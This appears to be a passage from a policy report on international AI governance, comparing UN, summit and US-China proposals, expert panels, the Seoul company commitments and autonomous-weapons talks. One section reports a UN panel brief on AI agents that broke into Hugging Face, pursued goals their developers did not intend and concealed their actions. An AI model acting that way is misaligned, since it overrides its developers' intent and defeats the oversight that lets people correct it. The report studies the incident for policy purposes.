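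Camelli and de Mooij, of New York University's Center on International Cooperation, offer a road map for the UN's new dialogue. They want it to deliver a single framework in which governments would manage AI's risks, distribute its benefits and make national rules compatible. Six annexes would contain the detail:

- a common framework for testing frontier models, with shared risk categories and thresholds for disclosure;
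- a declaration on protecting elections and public information;
- a plan to give more countries access to computing, data and skills;
- guidelines for governments' own use of AI;
- a mechanism to help national regulations work together;
- a paper on options for coordinating international AI bodies.

The first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026, would set the agenda and test assumptions. Governments and other participants would then develop their points of agreement before the second meeting, in May 2027. All UN members could take part, along with companies, scientists and civil society. Camelli and de Mooij argue that the UN's strength is its legitimacy, since 118 countries remain outside the existing international initiatives on AI governance.

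The road map includes a negotiated declaration and annexes for governments to negotiate and implement, but the General Assembly created the dialogue for informal exchange, without a mandate to negotiate. It also gave the dialogue two days a year and no new money from the regular budget. The dialogue could suggest subjects and draft ideas, but governments would need another forum, or a new mandate, to turn them into commitments.

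### Where the proposals agree and conflict

| Proposal | Who would take part | Channel of spread it touches | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN advisory body's panel and dialogue | Scientists on the panel; all UN members in the dialogue | None directly | To report and discuss |
| Godek and Elmgren's AIRID | American and Chinese officials, company and cyber experts | Theft, after it has happened | To notify and consult |
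| Center for American Progress's working group | American and Chinese officials, scientists, companies, safety groups | Published safety research, which it would widen | To discuss and recommend |
| Chan's joint measures | American and Chinese agencies and industry | Use of models through companies' services | Guidelines the two states agree on |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues' convention | A core group of states, eventually all | Weights, and the development of dangerous models | Binding on members |
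| Camelli and de Mooij's road map | All UN members, companies, civil society | Computing, data and skills, which it would widen | Whatever governments adopt |

Almost every proposal begins with common definitions or a shared way of classifying risks. There is less agreement about how many states should take part. Elmgren and Koh prefer two, the United States and China, because they lead in frontier AI and a small group has fewer competing agendas. Camelli and de Mooij fear that a small group would write rules that serve its own interests. Each added state makes mutual restraint harder to rely on, but an agreement between two states does not stop a company in a third from publishing the kind of model they restrict. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest a compromise that starts with a core group and later expands to universal membership, though states that join late may object to rules they did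 not write.

Most authors want both officials and specialists to attend. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend delegations that pair senior officials with technical experts, and point to a US-China meeting in Geneva in 2024 that stalled. But they want only a modest exchange of technical practices, without negotiation. The Center for American Progress would add independent safety groups and a statement by both presidents. Technical staff can exchange test methods quietly for years. A promise to slow a national industry has to come from leaders, whose involvement exposes the talks to the two countries' other disputes.

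The proposals differ more on military AI. Ruhl's hotline would cover it, while Godek and Elmgren would divide military issues between their subgroups and existing defence channels. Elmgren and Koh would have civilians run their channel. Cass-Beggs and colleagues leave military use to a possible later protocol, and the UN panel and dialogue cover only non-military AI. Excluding military AI makes agreement easier, but the exclusion is hard to apply to general-purpose models because an army can download the same weights as a hospital.

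Agreeing on an agenda is even harder. *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looks for common ground in more than 40 policy and company documents. An essay from CISS warns that strategic competition may overshadow the management of shared risks unless both governments bring their policies closer to their stated aims. If the first aim is to keep the two countries talking, it is sensible to start with the dangers they share.

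Few of the proposals would limit the spread of AI between states. Most try to make AI less dangerous wherever it is, through warnings, safeguards or common tests. Only the framework convention and the proposed agreement on superintelligence would restrict what states may build, and the convention could also include protocols on wider access. MacCarthy and Schonander would exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models from the talks. The Center for American Progress wants to keep arguments over distillation and export controls from taking up all the time. These subjects largely determine how fast AI reaches other states, but negotiating them would require Washington to bargain over its chip controls or Beijing to bargain over its companies' freedom to publish.

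## What have expert panels on AI achieved?

Expert panels on AI have worked for a single government, for a group of about 30 governments and for the whole UN. The first, an American commission, influenced the law more than the other two, but Congress created it to help the United States compete.

### The American commission

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in August 2018, through that year's defence law, to find ways of advancing AI to meet the country's security and defence needs. Leaders of congressional committees chose 12 of the 15 commissioners, the defence secretary chose two and the commerce secretary chose one. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. Other commissioners ran Oracle and Amazon's cloud business or held senior posts at Microsoft and Google. These companies sell computing to the government, and the commission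 later recommended much more public spending on AI.

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence made its advice easy for Congress to use. During 2020 it sent recommendations every quarter, some with draft legal text that staff could put straight into the next defence bill. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued the commission, and in June 2020 a federal judge ruled that the commission had to open its meetings to the public. Its final report, published in March 2021, ran to more than 700 pages and warned that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era".

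The commission treated the spread of AI mainly as a question of how to stay ahead of China. It expected little from controls on algorithms, because researchers publish so many of them, and looked for choke points in hardware instead. It judged the best to be the lithography machines that print circuits onto chips, since only Dutch and Japanese companies make the advanced types. It wanted the American, Dutch and Japanese governments to refuse almost all licences to sell these machines to China, as part of a plan to stay at least two generations ahead in chipmaking.

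| Recommendation | What happened |
|---|---|
| Subsidies and a tax credit for American chip factories | Congress approved a subsidy programme in January 2021 and paid for it, with a tax credit, in 2022 |
| Shared computing for academic researchers | Congress ordered a plan in January 2021, and a pilot began in 2024 |
| Refusing China advanced chipmaking machines, jointly with the Netherlands and Japan | The United States issued controls in October 2022, and the other two followed in 2023 |
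| A public pledge that only humans will decide to use nuclear weapons | The United States, Britain and France made a similar pledge in 2022 |
| A national academy to train digital specialists for government | Congress did not create it |
| Talks with Russia and China on AI and the risk of war | Washington suspended its strategic dialogue with Russia in February 2022; official AI talks with China began in May 2024 |

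The commission can't take all the credit for this. Chip companies had lobbied for the subsidies, and the Dutch government had been withholding the most advanced type of machine from China since 2019. But the commission also had influence inside the government. One commissioner, Jason Matheny, joined the White House in 2021 to work on technology and national security. Haas described this route to influence, in which experts take government posts.

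Most of what became law or policy served competition. The export controls slow the spread of AI to China but don't limit what American companies may build or publish. The commission saw some use in talking to rivals, and proposed discussing AI in the existing strategic dialogue with Russia, starting an equivalent with China, and holding a separate high-level dialogue with China on science and technology. These talks required the other government's agreement, whereas Congress could fund chip factories on its own. The commission opposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons, partly because it expected Russia and China to break their commitments.

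### The International AI Safety Report

At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the UK government, supported by 28 countries and the European Union (EU), commissioned a report on the current scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) describes how it worked. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it and had full editorial control. Representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN could comment on drafts and record disagreement, but could not block the text. Ireland's representative recorded a complaint that the interim report's tone was "excessively negative". The writers relied on published sources and could not use classified or company data.

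The interim report came out in May 2024, and the UK government published the first full edition in January 2025. The second edition, published in February 2026, estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. It said open-weight models helped research and gave poorer countries access to AI, but raised the same concerns as AISI about safeguards and recall.

The 2026 edition reported that criminals and state-linked attackers were already using AI in cyber operations. In one competition, an AI system had found 77% of the flaws in a set of real software. The report did not settle whether attackers or defenders would gain more. Its evidence on biological weapons was less direct. Several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon. Those safeguards reflect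 the companies' concern but don't measure how much the models would help a novice.

China, India and Britain were among the countries that backed the 2026 edition. The United States, whose government regulates most of the leading developers, had supported the earlier work. *Time* magazine reported in February 2026 that the US had commented on drafts of the new edition and then declined to back it.

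The International AI Safety Report has most clearly influenced other documents. Scientists who met in Singapore in 2025 to agree on priorities for safety research built on its first edition, and the UN panel's report cites the 2026 edition for at least six of its statements. There is little evidence so far that any government has restricted a model or refused an export because of the report, though it may have influenced officials in ways that leave no record.

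### The UN panel

In 2024, the UN's advisers recommended creating the UN panel. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), resolution A/RES/79/325, requires the panel to produce one summary report a year that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, and allows it to add thematic briefs. The panel assesses "existing research", and the resolution gives it no power to test models or to demand information from companies or governments.

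The panel must also avoid military matters. The UN General Assembly's June 2025 draft mentioned the non-military domain only when describing the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement, but the final text applies the limit to all of the panel's work. The panel has interpreted this limit as excluding chemical and biological misuse where it concerns the military, so it can discuss a terrorist who uses AI to make a weapon but not an army that does.

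The UN received more than 2,600 applications for the panel, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Secretary-General recommended 40 people for three-year terms. No more than two could share a nationality or an employer, none could work for the UN, and all had to disclose conflicts of interest. The resulting panel has two Americans, two Chinese and members from countries as small as Saint Kitts and Nevis. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, are the co-chairs.

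The General Assembly had adopted the resolution without a vote, but the United States demanded a vote on the panel's members. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to two, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. Newsday reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

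The panel first met in March and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, helped pay for the work. Its members are in "broad" agreement with the report, but none has to endorse every point.

Much of the discussion of spread by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) concerns how few countries have AI. In 2025, 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters was in the United States and 15% was in China. American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. At several steps in making AI chips, a single company holds 80% or more of the market. The panel considers this concentration a danger in itself, because a country that depends on foreign models and computing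 can lose access to them, and a supplier can coerce it by threatening to cut it off.

This makes open-weight models attractive. A country that downloads one can keep sensitive data at home and adapt the model to local languages, and the developer cannot cut off its access. But in a table comparing ways of releasing models, the panel rates the developer's ability to prevent misuse as "almost none" once the weights are public, and as the highest available "but currently insufficient" for closed models. The panel wants countries to close this safety gap before open-weight models become able to threaten national infrastructure, but it offers no threshold at which a developer should stop publishing weights.

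The report gives no figure for how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, and it does not examine export controls, stolen weights or distillation. These omissions make it less useful to anyone trying to control AI proliferation. They also reflect the priorities of many UN members, which mostly want AI to spread faster. When the Assembly appointed the panel, the group of developing countries asked for a fair part in shaping AI governance, and China urged the panel to make building countries' capacity a core issue.

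In September the panel devoted its first thematic brief to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief. Three conditions for losing control of an AI system had come together outside a laboratory: a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allowed it. The most obvious lesson was that people had neglected basic cyber security, but the panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it noted that a local failure could spread across borders.

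Secretary-General António Guterres endorsed the brief on 21 September, the day it appeared. On the same day, 22 countries declared that AI must remain under human control. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* credits the declaration to the leadership of Finland's president and Norway's prime minister. The brief is unlikely to have caused the declaration, because countries seldom negotiate a joint text in a day. The brief is the panel's latest known publication, and the panel's first full report is due in 2027.

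### Why ozone moved faster than climate

Supporters of AI panels often point to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments founded in 1988. The panels that advise members of the 1987 Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer, are a more encouraging precedent. In both cases, scientists from many countries reviewed the evidence and warned of serious harm. Governments have since ended almost all production of the chemicals the protocol covers, but carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60% higher than in 1990, when the IPCC published its first report.

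Scientific certainty does not explain the difference. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, when scientists were still debating what had caused the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. It took until March 1988 for a review led by the US space agency NASA to identify chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, as the main cause.

The ozone and climate agreements differed far more in their costs and benefits than in the science behind them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared American estimates in "Of Montreal and Kyoto" (2007). The US government had expected the Montreal Protocol to bring the country benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. Even if no other country had cut CFCs, the United States would still have gained about $1.4 trillion by doing so. One estimate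 for the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate put the American costs at $325 billion and the benefits at $12 billion. Such figures depend heavily on how economists value future harm, but they help explain why the United States led the first agreement and stayed out of the second.

Unlike the governments in the two-state game, the United States had reason to limit ozone-depleting chemicals even if other countries did not. Scientists only had to persuade the US government that doing so was in its own interest. Climate scientists have to persuade governments to accept large costs whose benefits depend on what other countries do, and no scientific report can guarantee that other countries will act.

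CFCs were also easier to replace. A few chemical companies made most of them, and the largest, DuPont, could expect to sell the substitutes. The protocol's technology panel included many engineers from industry, who told governments which uses could do without CFCs and how soon. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson argued that these technical assessments were a major reason for later cuts because they informed governments and also helped companies solve practical problems.

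The protocol's members must review their controls at least every four years, using the panels' assessments. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can tighten limits on chemicals already covered, and the change binds every member without a new treaty. In 1990 members agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for rich countries forward to 1996. The protocol also restricted trade with countries outside it and set up a fund to help poorer members comply. Climate negotiators also receive the IPCC's findings, but no majority of countries can impose deeper cuts on one that objects.

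The problem of managing AI resembles the ozone problem in that the most important equipment has few suppliers. In most other respects it resembles climate change, because AI promises large economic and military gains and nothing offers the same gains without the risk. Selling access to a closed model is a partial substitute for publishing its weights, but it does not give countries the independence that makes open-weight models attractive. A technology panel for AI could still help by establishing which safeguards keep working after a model's weights are published and how much they cost, since a company is more likely to adopt a precaution that another company has shown to be cheap.

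### Slow reports, private data and diluted findings

Critics doubt that an annual report can keep up with AI. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would become 3.3 to 8 times longer between annual reports. The American commission published its final report 20 months before ChatGPT was released.

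Shorter publications help panels report faster. The International AI Safety Report issued two updates in late 2025, and the UN panel's brief appeared about two months after the attack on Hugging Face became public. But the panel released its brief as an "advance unedited version", so the speed came partly from publishing before the final editing. Some findings also stay relevant longer than others. For example, the American commission's advice about chipmaking machines remained relevant after its account of AI models had become outdated. A panel can take more time over such lasting matters if it leaves the monthly measurements to institutes such as AISI.

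The lack of access to company data is harder to fix. According to the UN panel, government experts mainly receive the test results that developers choose to share. The panel can see even less. It reported in its brief that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Those figures came from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, which had published them in August after OpenAI let it investigate. If OpenAI had refused, the panel could not have forced it to give access.

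Appointing company staff brings knowledge but also a conflict of interest. One panel member, Joëlle Barral, is an executive at Google DeepMind, which builds frontier models. The ozone panels also relied on industry engineers, but their companies could profit from replacing CFCs, while an AI company may lose money if a panel finds its product dangerous. Guterres has invited experts from the leading companies to work with the panel, though they will still choose what information to share. This problem is smaller for open-weight models, which outsiders can test without permission. The panel could therefore commission or collect independent evidence on the models that spread most easily, if its members and donors wanted to.

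Seeking consensus can lead a panel to weaken its conclusions. Pouget and colleagues note that critics have accused the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of political compromise. Representatives of 195 governments approve its summaries line by line, and a full cycle takes five to seven years. Neither AI report is subject to a government veto. Bengio has the final word on the International AI Safety Report, and the UN panel's members can publish without agreeing on everything. The preliminary report gives a strong warning that weak risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

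The IPCC method is slow, but a government that has approved a sentence finds it harder to dismiss later, and its officials have had to learn the subject. Pouget and colleagues therefore wanted the UN to involve governments in writing its report and to leave a faster study of advanced AI to independent scientists elsewhere. They warned that a scientist-led UN panel might dilute its account of the risks without gaining the legitimacy that governments' participation brings. The General Assembly chose a design much like the one they had advised against. So far the panel has not diluted its account of the risks, and it is too early to tell whether it will lack legitimacy.

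The ban on prescribing policy involves a similar choice. Bengio told reporters that making recommendations would politicise the panel's work and "pollute" its ability to provide evidence, according to IPS's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference*. The ban may help a panel with American, Chinese and Russian members stay together, but it also lets every government agree with the report without changing its own policies. The American commission gave legislators draft laws, which it could do because it served one country with one set of interests.

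The two international reports overlap a good deal. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and both discuss misuse, open-weight models and loss of control. The UN panel also borrows the other report's idea of an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act on weak evidence or wait until it may be too late. Pouget and colleagues argue that both reports are needed because no single body can be fast, technically deep and open to every country. They propose that the UN report cover benefits and social effects as well as dangers, while the other concentrates on advanced AI. The UN panel's preliminary report does cover a wider range of subjects, from farming to children's rights, but its September brief dealt with the kind of risk that the other report already studies.

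A second panel would be most valuable if it brought in a government the first could not. In 2026, China took part in both panels and the United States backed neither. The General Assembly may reconsider the UN panel's terms at the session that opens in September 2027, a few months after the panel is due to give governments its first full report.

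## What have the UN dialogue, the summits and the military forums achieved?

Governments met in Geneva in July 2026 for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, five days after the UN panel published its preliminary report. They had already been discussing AI at a series of summits since 2023 and in talks on autonomous weapons since 2014. All these forums have produced documents. Evidence that they have changed how states or companies behave is harder to find, and the best of it concerns companies.

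### The UN Global Dialogue

According to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, the Dialogue's purpose is to discuss international cooperation, share good practice, and help AI contribute to development and narrow the digital divides between and within countries. Its four themes are AI's opportunities and implications, unequal access to AI, human rights, and safety, but its terms do not mention limiting dangerous capabilities.

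Like the panel, the Dialogue must exclude military AI. Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* reports that officials also stressed that it should complement other forums instead of centralising governance.

The organisers collected views for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions. According to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), governments were the only group that put capacity-building first, which means giving countries the computing, skills and institutions to develop and govern AI themselves. Most other groups put safety first. Only governments can make binding rules about what crosses their borders, and on average they came to Geneva wanting more AI to cross them.

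The meeting, held on 6 and 7 July, drew delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and more than 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), gave higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. Either way, there was little time for exchange, since a five-minute speech from each of 163 delegations would have taken more than 13 hours in total.

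The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, later published a non-binding summary. Such a summary is the chairs' own account of what they heard, and governments neither negotiate it line by line nor vote on it. The co-chairs observed four areas of "emerging convergence", according to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. One is that AI holds great promise if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access. Another is that gaps in infrastructure, computing, data and skills shape which countries can develop and govern AI. A government can agree with both without changing anything it does, and it has made no promise that it must defend later. It therefore cannot be caught in the kind of trap that Risse described, in which insincere words come to constrain the speaker.

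Before the meeting, in September 2025, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. China wants the UN to be the main forum, and its 2024 General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building had more than 140 co-sponsors. The G77, the largest group of developing countries at the UN, often speaks jointly with China and has similar priorities. In Geneva the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress (South Centre, *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026).

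These positions leave little support for using the Dialogue to limit proliferation. China and the G77 want AI to reach more countries. The United States restricts the spread of chips but does not want a UN body to have a say in it.

The second session is due in New York in May 2027. So far the Dialogue has produced a summary but no visible outcome. Five months is little time to produce one, but the Dialogue will be even harder to judge later, because the summary contains no commitment that anyone could check. The demand for money is more concrete. If rich countries pay for computing and training that they would not otherwise have funded, the Dialogue will have changed something, though the change will be wider access to AI.

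### From safety to investment

The AI summits began with a narrower subject and fewer countries. The Bletchley Park summit of 2023 dealt with the most advanced models, and its declaration acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) quotes this phrase as one half of a balance between AI's dangers and its benefits.

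| Summit | Main products | Position of the leading states |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | A declaration on the risks of frontier models; a scientific report | The United States and China both signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety commitments by companies; a ministers' promise to work on shared risk thresholds | China did not join the ministers' statement |
| Paris, February 2025 | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI; large investment announcements | China signed; the United States and Britain refused |
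| New Delhi, February 2026 | A declaration on spreading AI's benefits; more investment announcements | The United States and China both signed |

The clearest government action linked to Bletchley was the creation of institutes to test advanced models. Britain and the United States announced theirs around the time of the summit, and other countries followed. The British institute, now AISI, grew out of a task force the government had set up months earlier, so the summit was only partly responsible for it. But the summit gave other governments a model to copy and a deadline to announce something, and the institutes kept operating after the summits' focus moved away from safety. Their measurements of open-weight models are among the best evidence on how fast AI spreads.

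In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on common thresholds for severe risk, with a view to the next summit. The Paris statement contained none. By then the host's priorities had changed, and President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that worrying about safety would not win the AI future. Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore who had been principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI, writes in *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) that many attendees described the Paris meeting as "less of a forum on managing AI than a trade show".

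India then shifted the focus to AI's impact and the distribution of its benefits. Its government reported more than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges. The United States and Britain again joined the signatories. The declaration was voluntary and set no limits, which is probably why 88 countries and organisations with such different interests signed it.

Competition and a new American administration help to explain the change of subject, as does the way the summits are organised. They have no permanent secretariat and each host sets its own agenda, so no one is responsible for following up at one summit on the promises made at the last. A host that has invited investors also has little reason to check whether governments kept those promises. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, by contrast, the same two navies had to meet every year and account for what their captains had done.

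### Whether companies kept the Seoul commitments

The company commitments at Seoul were more specific than anything governments signed at the summits. Sixteen companies signed at first, and the number later rose to 20. They promised to define which levels of severe risk they would consider intolerable and to explain how they would keep their models below those levels. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep it below them, to protect unreleased model weights from intruders and insiders, and to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit.

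Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, graded the results in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They found twelve published frameworks and scored each against 65 criteria taken largely from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52%. Almost none of the frameworks set a numerical limit on the risk the company would tolerate, or said at what level of capability it would pause development.

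A company can get a low score without having broken its promise. SaferAI's standard is stricter than the Seoul text, and SaferAI grades documents, so a careful company with a vague policy would do badly. The Seoul summit may still have prompted nine of the twelve published frameworks, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before it opened. Some were late, including xAI's, which was published as a draft in time for Paris and in final form only in August 2025.

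What companies do is harder to check than what they publish. In the closest study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about a similar set of promises, made to the White House from 2023 onwards. Many of the Seoul signatories had also made those promises. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was a little over half. On securing model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. The method counts non-disclosure as failure, though a company may have good reasons to keep its defences secret. But a promise that nobody can verify gives a government little evidence of whether a rival's companies are protecting their weights from theft.

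Other disputes were about what the wording of the commitments meant. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing details of its safety tests. The company replied that it was meeting its commitments, and no one had the job of deciding who was right.

The frameworks may have had more effect by shaping the law. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a California statute, both from 2025, call for the largest developers to write and publish safety frameworks much like those promised in Seoul. Legislators could draw on practices that companies had already accepted, and a company that had published a framework had less reason to call such a requirement impossible. The idea came partly from the companies, so the summit was one of several steps that led to these rules.

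The commitments' effect on the spread of dangerous models is doubtful, because few of the companies that publish the strongest open weights signed them. DeepSeek and Moonshot were not among the 20 signatories. Z.ai signed under its earlier name, Zhipu AI, but its framework was not among the twelve that SaferAI graded. Two years after the summit, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 attempted all ten of CAISI's exploit-writing tasks.

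### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

A summit can change its subject when a new host takes over, but the talks on autonomous weapons have kept to one subject under a treaty with fixed members, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention restricts arms such as mines and incendiary bombs, and its 128 parties decide by consensus. It can produce law, as it did in 1995, when its members banned blinding lasers before armies had adopted them, and in 2003, when they agreed on rules for clearing unexploded weapons.

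The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons began to discuss autonomous weapons in 2014 and gave the work to a group of governmental experts that first met in 2017. In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles, among them that humans remain responsible for decisions to use such weapons. At the convention's review conference in December 2021, Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing a majority from opening negotiations on binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). The conference agreed only to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures during ten days of meetings in 2022.

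In 2023 the parties asked the experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (UN, 2025), which left open whether the result would be a treaty or a set of suggestions. The mandate ran until 2026, and campaigners suspected that it was long on purpose. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* argued that the mandate's supporters hoped to keep the work out of the General Assembly, where no state has a veto.

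By December 2025 the experts had provisionally agreed on how to characterise a lethal autonomous weapon system, according to GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). By their description, such a system joins at least one weapon to technology that lets it find, choose and attack a target with no human stepping in along the way. Chesterman names disputes over this definition as a main cause of delay, so even provisional agreement was progress, although no element was final until all of them were.

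The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a preparatory meeting, according to a UN transcript. Consensus required concessions. American and Russian delegations spent about 15 hours amending a draft in Geneva and removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*.

Support for a treaty was growing at the same time. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 by August 2026, before the next review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November.

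The UN conference on autonomous weapons ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November. Around 100 countries had called for binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so participants settled for "develop", as the conference president, Julien Thöni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

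The main military powers took different positions. RBC-Ukraine, relaying *The Guardian*, reports that diplomats accused Russia of deliberate delay but thought the Americans were looking for a statement everyone could accept. The American delegation mentioned that Presidents Xi and Trump had discussed human control of such weapons that week, but it would not accept a binding treaty. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement, while China and Iran were willing to consider a new protocol. China's support may be limited, since Human Rights Watch noted in 2021 that China favoured rules only on the use of these weapons, which would leave states free to develop them.

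Thöni called the result proof that diplomacy can still deliver. Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute campaigns against autonomous weapons, complained that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year", according to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The mandate is stronger than the one from 2021 because it sets a date and names an instrument as the goal. About 100 states now want binding rules, compared with the 40 that Human Rights Watch had counted earlier. None of this restricts armed forces, which can still buy and use any weapon that the existing laws of war allow. Activists say that a few have already used drones that choose their own targets.

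### The General Assembly and the threat of another route

The General Assembly can pass resolutions by majority vote. Its disarmament committee has passed one on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, with between 156 and 164 states in favour. The first, which asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, passed by 164 votes to five with eight abstentions, according to a UN record. The second set up talks in New York that were open to every state for the first time, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. In October 2026, 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument.

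The resolutions are not binding, but the votes show which states are changing position. The United States voted for the first resolution and against the 2025 one. That autumn it also joined Russia in opposing a resolution on military AI in general, which the committee approved by 166 votes to five, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

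A third vote that year shows why these counts should be read with caution. According to a UN press release, the General Assembly voted 118 to nine, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control over AI in the command systems of nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States voted against, although all three had pledged in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. The resolution tied its demand to the total elimination of nuclear weapons, which none of them accepts as a near-term obligation. A state can vote against a resolution and still support the conduct it would require, while a state without nuclear weapons gives up little by voting for it.

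The majority could also leave the convention and write its own treaty, as states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. In March 2026, the Reuters journalist Le Poidevin wrote that the experts' chair, Robert in den Bosch, saw a risk that some states would do this again. A breakaway treaty would bind its members sooner, but the states with the most advanced weapons would stay out. The landmine ban reduced production and trade even though the United States, Russia and China remained outside it. But several European members have recently withdrawn because they fear Russia, which shows that even a binding treaty depends on its members continuing to believe that restraint is safe.

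The majority's threat to leave the consensus talks may be useful even if they never leave. A state that wants to prevent a strict treaty has a reason to concede just enough to keep the majority in the talks. That would fit with Russia accepting a date and a named goal but no duty to negotiate.

### Responsible use without a treaty

Other military forums avoided the veto by asking for voluntary endorsements. The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action in The Hague in February 2023. The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a more detailed blueprint, which 61 states endorsed but China did not. At the third, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed a list of 20 principles, and neither the United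 States nor China was among them.

Endorsements fell as the texts became more practical, which suggests that the early texts drew wide support in good part because they were vague. Worse relations between Washington and its allies by 2026 also contributed. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said in Spain that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because each wanted responsible limits but none wanted to restrict itself more than its adversaries did. If he is right about these incentives, a fourth summit that only repeats good intentions will not help.

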